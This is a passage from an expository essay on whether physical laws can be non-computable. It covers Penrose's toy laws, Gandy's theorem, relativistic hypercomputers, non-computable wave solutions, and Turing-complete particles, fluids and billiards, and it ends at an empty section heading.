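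In one sense, though, non-computable laws are the normal case. Every program is a finite text, so all programs can be put in a numbered list. Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no such list can include every function from pairs of whole numbers to pairs of whole numbers. So almost all deterministic laws for such pairs are non-computable, and Penrose's are unusual mainly because he can state them in a sentence or two. This doesn't make non-computable physics likely. Physicists find laws by working out their consequences and comparing them with measurements, and a law that nobody could calculate with would be hard to find even if it were true.

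### Strong determinism

An ordinary deterministic law leaves open how the universe began. Penrose's first law fixes what follows from (0, 0) and what follows from (7, 2), but not which of them was the start. He uses "strong determinism" for the view that "the entire history of the universe is fixed, according to some precise mathematical scheme", including how it began.

This doesn't make the universe computable. A scheme consisting of Penrose's first law and the starting state (0, 0) allows exactly one history, and no program can print it. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) point out in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that the definition doesn't require the laws or the starting conditions to be computable.

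A non-computable starting state can make the future impossible to compute even if the law is very simple. Suppose the law is the doubling map and the binary digits of the starting number record which programs halt on a blank tape. Each step only deletes the first digit, but a program that could tell at every step whether the state was in the left or right half of the interval from 0 to 1 would solve the halting problem. Calude and colleagues add that the line between a law and a starting condition is partly a matter of convention, because a programmer can always write a program's input into the program itself.

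Penrose suspected that strong determinism in a single world would probably require a non-computable scheme, because otherwise people could calculate what they were going to do and then do something else.

### Gandy's theorem

The logician Robin Gandy, who was Turing's only PhD student, asked in 1980 what a machine can compute if it consists of discrete parts and follows deterministic rules. He made two physical assumptions: that parts can't be smaller than some minimum size, and that no effect travels faster than light. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, give an informal version of the four principles he built on these assumptions:

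1. A machine has a set of states, and a function F gives the next state from the present one.
2. Parts can make up larger parts, which can make up still larger ones, but each machine has a limit on how complex this structure can be.
3. Each machine has a limit on the number of types of basic part.
4. What happens to each part in a step depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size. Gandy called this local causation and considered it the most important of the four.

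The fourth principle follows from the physical assumptions because an effect can travel only a limited distance in one step, and only a limited number of parts fit within that distance.

Conway's Game of Life satisfies all four of Gandy's principles. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. These nine cells have 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements, so the entire law fits in a table with one entry for each. A Turing machine can update any finite pattern by going through the cells one at a time and looking up each neighbourhood. Gandy proved that every machine satisfying his principles is computable. The general proof is much harder than this example, partly because any number of parts may act on the same region at once.

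Penrose's first universe must violate at least one of the four principles, and which one depends on how it stores its state. If it stores m and n as two rows of marks, adding a mark is a local change, but the choice between the two cases depends on all of m, and a row can be too long for any neighbourhood of fixed size. This violates local causation. If each number is instead a single indivisible part, everything is local, but the universe needs infinitely many types of part, which violates the third principle. No other computable way of storing the state could satisfy all four principles, because then, by Gandy's theorem, a program could compute every transition, and no such program exists.

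The tile universe has the same problem. Its state contains only the shapes, while the next step depends on whether they can cover areas of any size. Letting a local machine take many small steps for each of Penrose's steps wouldn't help either. The machine could run U on m and move to the right state if U halted, but if U never halted, the machine would never finish the step.

Gandy's theorem does not prove that physics is computable, because nobody knows whether the world satisfies his principles. He excluded analogue machines, whose states vary continuously, and some Newtonian machines, such as those with rigid rods of any length or messengers of any speed. Copeland and colleagues add that the first principle doesn't directly cover machines that use chance or whose parts aren't synchronized.

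The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed in 1969 that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by local rules, as in the Game of Life. If he was right, Gandy's theorem would rule out laws like Penrose's. Copeland and colleagues think he was wrong, partly because a computation needs hardware and nobody has a good account of what the universe's hardware would be. But the universe doesn't have to be a computer for its laws to be computable, so they could be computable even if Zuse was wrong.

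### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis itself doesn't settle the question either, because it is about what people can compute by following rules. In his *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, Penrose (2012) accepts the thesis and treats whether the universe operates computably as a separate question. He also objects to defining computation as whatever physical objects can do. Every physical system would then compute by definition, and we would need a new word to ask whether the laws of nature are computable in Turing's sense.

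"Physical Church–Turing thesis" is a name for several claims about that question. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguished a modest version from a bold one, and Copeland and colleagues added a "super-bold" one.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Physical computers can compute only what a Turing machine can compute | A device that correctly solves the halting problem |
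| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any required precision | A physical process that no program can follow, even if nobody can use it as a computer |
| Super-bold | Every aspect of any physical system's behaviour is Turing computable | A kind of physical system for which no algorithm can always answer a question such as "is its motion periodic?" |

The bold version implies the modest one, and the super-bold version implies both. If our universe had a law like Penrose's, the bold version would be false. The modest version would be false too if someone could set the state to (m, m + 1) and read the next state.

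The super-bold version faces a possible counterexample even without exotic laws, because no algorithm could tell, for every starting tape, whether a mechanical Turing machine with an endless tape would ever halt. This refutes the super-bold version only if such a machine counts as a physical system. Copeland and colleagues allow idealised systems that obey the actual laws of nature, but note that there is no consensus about which idealisations are acceptable.

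They conclude that the bold version is an empirical hypothesis, and they know of no empirical evidence against it. The modest version depends partly on physics and partly on what "compute" means. The best-known possible counterexample to both is a machine that avoids the need to wait forever.

### The relativistic machine

Malament–Hogarth spacetimes are solutions of Einstein's equations of general relativity in which a computer can run forever along one path, and an observer on another path can receive signals from the entire run within, say, an hour on her own clock.

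The observer wants to know whether a program halts on a given input. She writes down 0, for "never halts", and sends the program and input to the computer. The computer runs the program and sends her a signal only if it halts. If she receives the signal, she changes the 0 to a 1. When her hour is up, the computer's endless run lies entirely in her past, so the number she has written is correct.

István Németi and his colleagues have worked out the most realistic version, which uses a huge, slowly rotating black hole. The computer stays outside and the observer falls in. Such a black hole has an outer horizon, which lets nothing back out, and an inner horizon. As the observer approaches the inner horizon, events outside appear to speed up without limit, and she reaches it after a finite time on her own clock. In a large enough black hole, the tidal forces at the outer horizon would be too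 weak to tear her apart.

The machine consists of two ordinary computers, and its signals travel no faster than light, so it seems to satisfy Gandy's principles. But Gandy's theorem implies that no machine satisfying them can solve the halting problem. Copeland and colleagues trace the conflict to Gandy's unstated assumption that every stage has one immediately before it that determines it. When the final answer is 0, it is correct because no signal came at any of the computer's infinitely many stages, and there is no last stage that could determine the answer. The starting state still fixes the answer, so they count the machine as deterministic in the usual sense.

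Whether it counts as computing is less clear. Copeland and colleagues say that it does under several current philosophical accounts of physical computation, but not if computing means carrying out an algorithm in the classical sense. An algorithm in that sense has no step that comes after infinitely many others.

The physical objections are more serious. The critics cited include John Earman and John Norton (1993), Aaronson and Piccinini, and Németi's group is said to have replied resourcefully. One problem is that the speeding-up that makes the machine work also raises the frequency and energy of the computer's signal. The later the computer sends the signal, the more energy it has on arrival, without limit, so a late signal could destroy the observer. The computer could compensate by using lower frequencies the longer it has been running. But the wavelength would have to grow exponentially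 with the delay, and would soon be larger than the black hole.

The computer also cannot control the starlight and other radiation that falls in, which gains energy in the same way. Penrose noticed this effect in the late 1960s, and many physicists expect it to destroy the inner horizon of any real black hole.

The computer must also have unlimited memory and energy, and the black hole must last forever, although Stephen Hawking's theory predicts that black holes left alone slowly evaporate. Adding matter could keep the hole from evaporating, but this would take an unlimited amount. Németi and his colleagues nevertheless maintain that their design doesn't conflict with accepted scientific principles and that people might build one some day. For now it is better to treat the design as a sign that general relativity by itself doesn't guarantee computability.

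The design also depends on a place where determinism is in doubt. In the exact solution for a rotating black hole, an earlier state of the outside world fixes what happens only up to the inner horizon. Beyond it, the singularity inside the hole could send out signals that the earlier state does not determine. The observer can be sure that no signal is coming only when she reaches the inner horizon, and just beyond it a stray signal from the singularity could make her change a correct 0 to a 1. So the starting state fixes her final answer only if nothing comes out of the singularity. Penrose allowed in 1990 that ordinary determinism might fail in extremely strong gravity.

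Even if someone built the machine, it would be hard to confirm that it worked. Anyone could check a 1 by running the program until it halted, but no finite run would confirm a 0. Any finite list of answers agrees with some computable function, so data alone could not show that a process is non-computable. Physicists could have good reason to believe in a non-computable process only if a theory they had tested in other ways implied that it exists.

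## Can ordinary physical equations turn computable data into a non-computable result?

Penrose invented his non-computable laws, but in 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found non-computability in the wave equation, which physicists use for sound and light. They constructed an initial wave that a program can compute to any precision, and proved that the wave it turns into is not computable. The solution is unique, so the initial wave still determines the later one.

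For a wave of height u travelling at speed 1 in three dimensions, the equation is:

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²

Suppose that at time zero the wave is momentarily at rest and a function f gives its height at each point. A program computes f if, given good enough approximations to any point's coordinates, it can output the height there to any requested precision.

### How focusing brings out a derivative

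Kirchhoff's formula gives the later wave directly. To find u at a point P at time t, we take the average M(t) of f over the sphere of radius t around P, since these are the points from which a wave is just arriving. Then:

u(P, t) = d/dt [t M(t)] = M(t) + t M′(t)

A program that can compute f can also compute the average M. The trouble comes from M′, the rate at which the average changes as the sphere grows. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions*, use the simplest case, in which f depends only on the distance r from a centre, so f = q(r). Every point on the sphere of radius t around the centre then has the same height, q(t), and the formula becomes:

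u(centre, t) = q(t) + t q′(t)

Away from the centre, steep slopes in different parts of the sphere tend to cancel out in the average, but at the centre they all arrive together and add up. So if q is computable but its slope at distance 2π is not, the height at the centre at time 2π is not computable either. This can't happen with a wave on a stretched string that starts at rest, because its later height is ½f(x + t) + ½f(x − t), which contains no derivative.

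### A computable function with a non-computable slope

In 1971, John Myhill published a computable function whose derivative is continuous but not computable. Such functions are possible because a ripple can be very low and still steep. For example, sin(Nx)/N never rises above 1/N, but its slope at x = 0 is 1 for every N.

To build one, number all programs from 1 and run them in parallel on blank tapes. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the numbers of the programs that halt, in the order in which they do so. Then define:

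g(x) = 2^(−p₁) sin(2x)/2 + 2^(−p₂) sin(4x)/4 + 2^(−p₃) sin(8x)/8 + …

To compute g(x), we wait until n programs have halted and add up the first n terms. The remaining terms come to less than 1/2ⁿ, so g is computable.

The slope of g at zero is s = 2^(−p₁) + 2^(−p₂) + 2^(−p₃) + …, where p₁, p₂, p₃, … are the numbers of the programs that halt. If we could compute s, we could solve the halting problem. To find out whether program 20 halts, for example, we would run all the programs until the terms for those that had halted added up to more than s − 2⁻²⁰. If program 20 was still running at that point, it would never halt, because adding its term would take the total past s.

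We can still estimate the slope by computing g(h)/h for smaller and smaller h. The estimates converge to s, but no program can calculate how small h must be for a given accuracy. A forecaster in Penrose's first universe has the same problem.

To get a non-computable wave, we shift g so that its zero lies at distance 2π, fade it out smoothly on either side, and use the result as q. Boche and Pohl use a more regular function whose slope is non-computable at only one point. By contrast, in 1997 Pour-El and Ning Zhong found a computable initial wave whose solution isn't computable on any region of space and time, however small.

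### Which equations preserve computability?

Pour-El and Richards later found a general test for linear operators, which are rules that turn one function into another and preserve addition and multiplication by constants. A linear operator is bounded if, for some fixed number C, the size of the output is never more than C times the size of the input. If size means greatest height, integration over a fixed interval is bounded. Differentiation isn't, because sin(Nx) has height 1 and a slope of up to N, however large N is.

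*The First Main Theorem and Its Applications* (Pour-El and Richards, 2017), a chapter of a book first published in 1989, shows that a linear operator turns every computable function it applies to into a computable one if and only if the operator is bounded. The theorem has two technical conditions, which the standard operators of physics satisfy. One is that a program can apply the operator to a list of simple functions from which it can approximate all the others. If the operator is unbounded, one can build a counterexample much like g by adding up small inputs that have large effects, using the halting problem to set the inputs' sizes.

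The theorem explains why heat behaves differently from waves. When heat spreads through a body with no heat source, the maximum temperature never rises, so the operator is bounded. *The Structure of Computability in Analysis and Physical Theory* concludes that heat always dissipates computably from a computable start, while waves need not propagate computably. Focusing can turn a very low ripple into a high peak, and no fixed C limits the increase if the ripple's wavelength can be arbitrarily short.

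Pour-El and Richards had published another example in 1979, which is easy to confuse with the wave. It is an ordinary differential equation, y′ = f(t, y) with y(0) = 0, in which f is computable and solutions exist, but none of them is computable. Oliver Aberth had found a similar equation in 1971. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports that if such an equation has only one solution, that solution is computable. Both equations must therefore have more than one solution, so neither determines a future that no program can compute. Roughly, a program can work out a band that contains every solution and keep narrowing it, and the band eventually becomes as narrow as we want only if there is a single solution.

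### Weihrauch and Zhong's reply

A program can compute the height of the initial wave but not its slope, and focusing carries this non-computable slope into the height of the later wave. Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, showed that a program can compute the later wave if it also receives the initial slopes. Kirchhoff's formula then needs only the average, over the sphere, of f plus t times its outward slope, and averaging does not amplify errors. A single program works for every continuously differentiable initial wave, but it takes in heights and slopes and returns only heights, so one order of differentiability is lost. Weihrauch and Zhong also proved that wave propagation is computable on Sobolev spaces, which measure a function's size by its height and derivatives, averaged over space.

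One such measure is energy, which depends on the squares of the wave's slope and of its rate of change in time. The wave equation conserves energy, so an error that is small in energy stays exactly as small. As Ketland (2000) pointed out on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, Pour-El and Richards had proved that the solution is always computable if energy is the measure of size. This is consistent with their 1981 result, because an error can have very little energy and still make the computed wave's height wrong at one point. A spike of height 1 and width w has a slope of about 1/w in a volume of about w³, so its energy is only about w.

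Quantum mechanics has a natural measure of the same kind. *A Variational Framework for the Complexity of PDE Solutions* (Suarez Cardona, Boche and Kutyniok, 2025) reviews a result on the Schrödinger equation without outside forces. If the size of a function is measured by the integral of the pth power of its absolute value, the equation preserves the computability of every computable starting state only when p is 2. For p = 2, the integral is the total probability, which the equation conserves.

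Smoothness also helps in a simpler way, by limiting the error in estimating a slope. If the slope of q changes at a rate of at most K, the estimate [q(r + h) − q(r)]/h is wrong by at most Kh/2, so a program that knows K can calculate the slope to any accuracy. The computable initial waves that produce non-computable solutions therefore have no limit on how sharply they curve. They are too rough for the second derivatives in the wave equation to exist everywhere, so the waves that develop from them are solutions only in a weaker sense. If the initial wave is computable and smooth enough for the equation to hold literally, the solution is computable on any bounded region.

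*Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2013) extends the positive result to waves in a region whose boundaries absorb energy, if the derivatives of the initial wave stay within known limits. The proof gives no upper bound on how long the calculation takes.

### Could anyone measure a non-computable wave?

The choice of function space determines which errors count as small, so physically it describes what an experimenter can control. If she controls only the heights, an error of height ε with N ripples per unit of distance can change the height at the centre after time t by something like tNε. N has no limit, so no precision in the heights is enough. This is worse than chaos, where errors grow by a limited factor over a fixed time. Myrvold, in *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, concludes that an experiment can't test such a prediction,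 because a testable prediction must change only slightly when the conditions change slightly.

*Non-computable waves* (Weihrauch, 2000), a post in the same mailing-list discussion, considers whether anyone could use the wave as a computer that beats a Turing machine. Nobody could prepare the initial wave exactly, since that would mean controlling infinitely many properties. An experimenter could prepare a series of waves whose heights get closer and closer to the right ones. The results would converge on the non-computable wave if the slopes also got closer to the right ones, but not otherwise. To set the slopes, she would need a list of them that no program can produce, which means supplying the non-computable information she hoped to get from the wave.

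A real detector would also miss the effect at the centre. It takes some time to respond, so it measures an average. Because the height at the centre is the derivative of t q(t), its average between times a and b is:

[b q(b) − a q(a)] / (b − a)

The formula for the average height over an interval contains no slope, so a program can compute it. As the interval shrinks, the averages approach the non-computable height, but no program can calculate, for every desired accuracy, how short the interval must be.

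Perales-Eceiza and colleagues stress that undecidability belongs to the mathematical model, not the physical system. The model here allows ripples of any wavelength, but sound in ordinary air can't have wavelengths much shorter than the distance a molecule travels between collisions, about 70 nanometres. The 1981 result therefore gives little reason to doubt the bold physical Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system. It does show that a simulation can be unreliable if its programmer knows the heights of a wave but nothing about its slopes.

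### Comparing two numbers

Non-computable results can also arise in problems much simpler than wave motion, such as testing whether two numbers are equal. No program can do this correctly for every pair of computable real numbers, each given by a program that approximates it to any desired precision. For each program p, let x_p be 2^(−s) if p halts after s steps and 0 if it never halts. Running p for n steps is enough to compute x_p to within 1/2ⁿ. But x_p equals 0 exactly when p never halts, so a reliable test for equality with 0 would solve the halting problem.

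Any law with a jump can therefore give a non-computable sequence of results. Under the earlier rule of going left below zero and right otherwise, we can compute the starting positions −x₁, −x₂, −x₃ and so on, but no program can compute the whole list of directions. A program can always give a correct answer if we allow a small overlap, accepting either "below zero" or "above minus a thousandth" when both are true.

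Boche and Pohl use the same fact to show that no program can reliably detect non-computable waves. They take an initial wave that produces a non-computable height at the centre at time 2π, and multiply it by a number λ from 0 to 1. The height is then computable exactly when λ = 0, so a program that halted exactly when the height was computable would confirm that λ = 0. Another program can confirm that λ is above 0. Running both would therefore always determine whether λ is 0, which no program can do. They also rule out a program that halts exactly when the height is *not* computable.

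Boche and Pohl conclude that digital models of the physical world can't in general be trustworthy, and that people can solve some of these problems by "creative work" where machines can't. The proof shows that no single method works for every initial wave, but it gives no reason to think that a person could do better when given an arbitrary program for λ. Engineers can still restrict the waves they simulate, and Boche and Pohl list restrictions on a function's smoothness that make its derivative computable.

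### What has changed since?

Researchers have recently found more examples, but these don't overturn Weihrauch and Zhong's reply. In October 2026, *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions* gave a similar result for linear differential equations combined with algebraic constraints, which engineers use to model electrical networks. A computable and quite regular input can produce a unique solution whose value is non-computable at certain computable times.

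The cause can again be a derivative. For example, if an ideal capacitor is connected directly to an ideal voltage source, the current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. A program may be able to compute the voltage but not its rate of change. Adding any resistance in series removes the problem, because the current then depends on the present voltage and a weighted average of past voltages. Real wires have some resistance unless they are superconducting.

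For a linear operator, a small change in the input either has a limited effect everywhere or can have an unlimited effect everywhere. Myrvold pointed out that a nonlinear equation might fall in between. Its solutions could depend continuously on the data, while no program could calculate how precise the data must be for a given accuracy in the solution. Such an equation might turn computable data into a non-computable result without any discontinuity. Myrvold also warned that the known examples of non-computable results may all involve discontinuity only because those are the easiest to find. Suarez Cardona and colleagues give conditions under which solutions of some nonlinear equations are computable, but these conditions don't cover every equation in physics.

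Their review also shows that a computable solution can take a great deal of computation. Even for the heat equation, no method can always compute the solution in polynomial time from data that are easy to compute, unless every problem in #P is also easy. (#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has.) The amount of computation grows with the number of digits requested, and engineers rarely need more than a few, so this result doesn't make ordinary heat simulations impractical.

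## Can the long-run fate of a system be undecidable when every step is computable?

In the wave equation, the non-computable height appears at a definite time. For the systems in this section, a program can compute the state at any given time from an exact starting state. But no program can tell, for every starting state, whether the system will ever reach a certain region, because these systems can act as computers.

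The usual proof of undecidability starts with a universal Turing machine and represents each of its configurations (tape, head position and internal state) by a point in the system's space of states. The system's motion must carry the point for each configuration to the point for the next one. The points for halted configurations make up a region, which the system enters exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether the system enters this region would solve the halting problem. As Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out, natural systems don't look much like Turing machines, so researchers often use tilings or cellular automata as an intermediate step.

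### Moore's generalized shift

The doubling map deletes one binary digit at each step. If we keep the deleted digits on the other side of the point, the state becomes a row of digits that is endless in both directions, and each step just moves the row one place to the left. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, allowed the map to rewrite a few digits near the point before each move, and to choose the direction of the move from what it reads there. He called this a generalized shift. His example reads one digit to the left of the point and two to the right:

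| Digits read | Digits written | The row then moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.11 | right |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | left |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | left |
| 0.11 | 0.00 | right |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | left |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | right |
| 1.10 | 0.11 | left |
| 1.11 | 0.01 | right |

Suppose the row is …0001.1000…. The digits around the point are 1.10, so the map replaces them with 0.11, which gives …0000.1100…. It then moves the row one place to the left, which gives …0001.1000… again, so this row is a fixed point of the map. If we hold the row still and move the point instead, we see a pair of 1s travelling to the right, much like the "gliders" in the Game of Life.

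A row of zeros ends up doing nearly the same thing. It goes through …000.0110…, …0010.1100…, …0001.0000…, …0000.1000… and …0011.1000…. From then on the map reads 1.10 at every step, so the pair of 1s stays at the point while the extra 1 moves further and further left. Other rows repeat, such as …00010.10100…, which comes back after seven steps.

The map is also reversible. After a move to the left, the digit just right of the point is always 1, and after a move to the right it is always 0. The present row therefore shows the direction of the last move, so one can work out the previous row. Reversibility will matter for particles and fluids, because two different paths in a frictionless mechanical system can't merge.

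A generalized shift with a bigger table can simulate any Turing machine. We write the machine's internal state on the tape, just right of the point and just left of the symbol that the machine is scanning. Turing's first machine, for example, starts in state A, in which it prints 0, steps right and enters state B. With □ for a blank square, the row at the start is …□□.A□□…. The map reads □.A□, writes □.0B and moves the row left, which gives …□0.B□…. The map must also read the symbol to the left of the point because, when the machine steps left, its state moves to the other side of that symbol. To return to a row of 0s and 1s, we can replace each symbol and each state with its own block of binary digits.

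### From a row of digits to a moving particle

We can turn a row into a point in a square by reading the digits to the right of the dot as a number y and the digits to the left, going outwards, as a number x. We write both numbers in base 3, with a 2 in place of each 1, to leave gaps between the points that represent rows. These gaps will be useful later. Moore's fixed point …0001.1000… then has x = 2/3 and y = 2/3.

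All the rows with 1.10 around the point lie in the rectangle with x between 2/3 and 1 and y between 2/3 and 7/9. Writing 0.11 lowers x by 2/3 and raises y by 2/9. Moving the row left takes the first digit off y and puts it at the front of x, so it triples distances in the y direction and divides distances in the x direction by three. The two operations together give:

(x, y) → ((x + 4/3)/3, 3y − 4/3)

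This formula leaves (2/3, 2/3) fixed, as it should. The other lines of the table work the same way. The generalized shift therefore cuts eight rectangles out of a square, stretches each one in one direction, squeezes it by the same factor in the other, and moves it so that none of the resulting rectangles overlap. Because there are gaps between the rectangles, we can join the pieces into a single smooth map.

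Moore then replaced the map with a particle bouncing among mirrors. The particle travels upwards through a horizontal plane and crosses it at the point (x, y). Mirrors above the plane stretch, squeeze and redirect the beam of possible paths from each rectangle, and send the particle round to cross the plane again from below. To widen a beam, Moore used two parabolic mirrors with the same focus. The first brings parallel paths together at the focus, and the second makes them parallel again. If the second has three times the focal length of the first, the beam comes out three times as wide.

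Each rectangle needs one set of mirrors, so a finite number is enough. Moore added that a smooth force field could replace the mirrors, so that a single particle moving in three dimensions could carry out any computation. A starting tape has only finitely many non-blank symbols, so if a blank is coded as a block of zeros, the particle's starting position is a pair of fractions that can be written down exactly. For a universal machine, no algorithm can decide, for every such position, whether the particle will ever pass through the "halted" part of the plane.

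### How this differs from chaos

The long-run behavior of a chaotic system may be easy to work out if its starting state is known exactly. For example, if the doubling map starts from a fraction p/q, every later state can also be written as a fraction with denominator q. There are at most q such states, so the trajectory must start repeating within q steps. A program can check whether the trajectory ever enters a given interval with rational endpoints by running the map until a state repeats. Reachability is therefore decidable for every rational starting state, even though the map is chaotic.

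This method fails for a generalized shift that simulates a universal machine. The machine can keep writing on blank tape, so the fractions can get longer forever without any state repeating. In general, all one can do is run the system and see what happens, which Wolfram calls computational irreducibility.

Small errors may grow more slowly than in a chaotic system. A move to the left stretches differences in y, and a move to the right shrinks them, so an error keeps growing only if the row keeps moving the same way. In Moore's simulations of his example, the row wandered back and forth, and its typical distance from where it began grew only as the square root of the number of steps. An unknown digit 1,000 places from the point would then begin to matter after about a million steps, compared with 1,000 steps in the doubling map. In some other generalized shifts, the distance grows only as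 the logarithm of the number of steps.

So a forecaster with imperfect measurements can often predict a generalized shift much better than the doubling map, though one with perfect knowledge may predict it worse. Chaos and undecidability can each occur without the other. *Towards a Fluid Computer*, a survey by Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2024), gives further evidence using topological entropy, which measures how fast the number of distinguishable trajectories grows. A positive value is a common sign of chaos. Most known universal Turing machines have positive entropy, but some have zero entropy.

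### Simulations that cheat

A system can look like a computer simply because its starting state already contains the answer. Take the numbers x_p from the previous section, where x_p is 2^(−s) if program p halts after s steps and 0 if it never halts. If we start the doubling map at x_p, it reaches ½ if p halts and stays at 0 forever if p doesn't. This doesn't show that the doubling map is Turing complete, even though each x_p is computable, because the map only shifts binary digits that had to be worked out by running p.

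*Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) rules this out by requiring a program that outputs the exact coordinates of each encoded configuration in finite time. x_p fails this requirement, because writing it down exactly means knowing whether p halts. The paper also requires the system to go through the machine's configurations one by one. Otherwise, a builder could find out which inputs make the machine halt, then put up walls that send the ball for each input straight to the right place. Moore's construction meets both requirements.

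### Fluids that compute

Moore asked in 1991 whether a moving fluid could compute. *Constructing Turing Complete Euler Flows in Dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) describes a mathematical flow that can. The flow is steady, meaning the velocity at each point never changes, but a speck of dust in the fluid still moves. The undecidable question is whether the speck ever enters a given region.

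They began with a reversible universal machine, in which no two configurations lead to the same next one. Charles Bennett had shown in 1973 that reversible machines can carry out any computation. The machine's generalized shift gives a map of the square, and they filled in the gaps to extend it to a smooth map of a disk that preserves area and leaves the edge fixed. They then designed a flow around a ring-shaped tube. A speck that crosses the disk at one point goes once round the tube and crosses the disk again at the point given by the map, so each trip is one step of the computation.

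The flow also has to obey the Euler equations, which describe an incompressible fluid without viscosity. Cardona and colleagues used a theorem of John Etnyre and Robert Ghrist, which shows that any flow of a certain geometric type obeys these equations if distances are measured in a suitable way. They could therefore design the flow first and then choose the geometry to suit it. The fluid fills a three-dimensional sphere, which is a closed space without edges, like the surface of a ball but with one more dimension. Distances are the usual ones for such a sphere except inside the tube, where they are chosen to fit the flow and, according to the 2024 survey, can be very intricate.

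The survey also proves that this specially built geometry can't be optimal by a standard criterion of Shiing-Shen Chern and Richard Hamilton. With an optimal geometry, each trip round the tube would only rotate the disk, and such a flow can't compute. Each speck travels round a circle or winds over the surface of a doughnut, so we can tell whether it ever enters a region by checking whether that circle or surface meets the region. In 2024, Cardona and colleagues still listed it as an open problem whether a steady Euler flow can be Turing complete on a sphere with its usual geometry.

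There is a steady Euler flow that computes in ordinary flat space, but it has infinite energy. Each starting tape has its own endless strip of a plane, and the flow carries a particle along the strip past marks at heights 1, 2, 3 and so on. The particle's position at height k represents the machine's configuration after k steps, so designing the flow at that height requires working out the first k steps of the run. The flow does go through the configurations in order, but it is closer to a record of every run than to a machine with a few fixed rules.

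Viscosity stops the flow on the sphere from computing for long. If M is the initial strength of the flow and ν the viscosity, the velocity dies away as Me^(−νt). By time t, a speck has covered only as much of its path as it would cover without viscosity, at strength 1, in a time of:

(M/ν)(1 − e^(−νt))

This never exceeds M/ν. With M = 1 and ν = 0.01, for example, the speck never gets further than it would in 100 units of time without viscosity. The machine therefore completes only finitely many steps, so it no longer makes reachability undecidable.

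Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in *Turing Complete Navier-Stokes Steady States via Cosymplectic Geometry* that a universal computer can also be built out of steady flows of a viscous fluid. The Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity to the Euler equations, but the viscous force can be zero even when the fluid is moving, as in a uniform stream. Dyhr and colleagues used flows with no viscous force anywhere, which stay the same whatever the viscosity. They again had to change the geometry of the space to suit the flow, a change they call "generally not small". The method works on some closed spaces, such as a three-dimensional version of a doughnut's surface, but not on a sphere. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether a viscous flow that changes over time can also be universal.

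These results show that the form of the fluid equations doesn't rule out undecidable paths, but they give no reason to expect such paths in a river or a pipe, where nobody can choose the geometry of space.

### One ball on a flat table

Miranda and Ramos showed that a single billiard ball on a flat table with fixed walls can compute. The ball moves in a straight line without friction and bounces off each wall at the angle at which it arrived. Earlier theoretical billiard computers had used many balls or moving walls, and Moore's particle needed three dimensions. Moore had suspected that simpler systems might be unable to compute.

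Moore's particle crosses a plane, so its position there gives two numbers, one for each half of the tape. A ball on a flat table crosses a line, which gives only one. Miranda and Ramos therefore combined the halves by taking digits from the right and left of the tape in turn. If t₀ is the symbol at the centre of the tape, t₁ the next to the right and t₋₁ the next to the left, the number is:

x = 2(t₀/3 + t₋₁/9 + t₁/27 + …)

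Moving the whole tape would now scramble the digits in a complicated way, so the construction keeps the tape in place and moves the head instead. Each head position k has its own section of the line, of length 3^(−1−|k|), which contains a shrunken copy of every possible tape. A pair of parabolic walls can move the head one square by sending the ball from one section to the next.

Reading the tape is the hard part, because the symbol under the head may now be a long way down the digits of x, and the wall has to send the ball one way for a 0 and the other way for a 1. Miranda and Ramos used a zigzag wall with a separate facet for every combination of the earlier digits. When the head is k squares to the right of the centre, this takes 2^(2k+1) facets, each 3^(−3k−2) wide. If the line is a metre long and the head is ten squares to the right, the wall needs about two million facets, each narrower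 than a proton.

The head can move any distance, so each such wall has infinitely many facets, crowded together towards its two ends. The wall is smooth everywhere else, and the table needs only finitely many of these walls. Still, this is a more extreme idealisation than Moore's, which uses a finite number of ordinary curved mirrors.

The table can also be used to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a path is periodic. The ball leaves its starting wall at a right angle. If the machine halts, the ball hits a final wall at a right angle, retraces its path, bounces off the starting wall and repeats the trip forever. If the machine never halts, the path can't be periodic. Because the machine is reversible, a run that repeated any configuration would also have to return to its starting configuration, but Miranda and Ramos designed the machine so that no rule leads back to its initial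 state. The path is therefore periodic exactly when the machine halts.

Real walls are never perfectly hard, and Miranda and Ramos suggest that the result matters for smooth forces too, because a ball between very steep but smooth walls moves almost like a billiard ball. But this approximation holds only for a limited time, and it fails for balls that just graze a wall. The undecidable questions are about unlimited time, so the approximation doesn't show that any particular table with soft walls has undecidable paths. Miranda and Ramos describe their link to the motion of planets and stars as an analogy. Moore thought it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity could be as complex as his particle, but the 2024 survey lists this as an open problem.

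### Infinite size instead of infinite time

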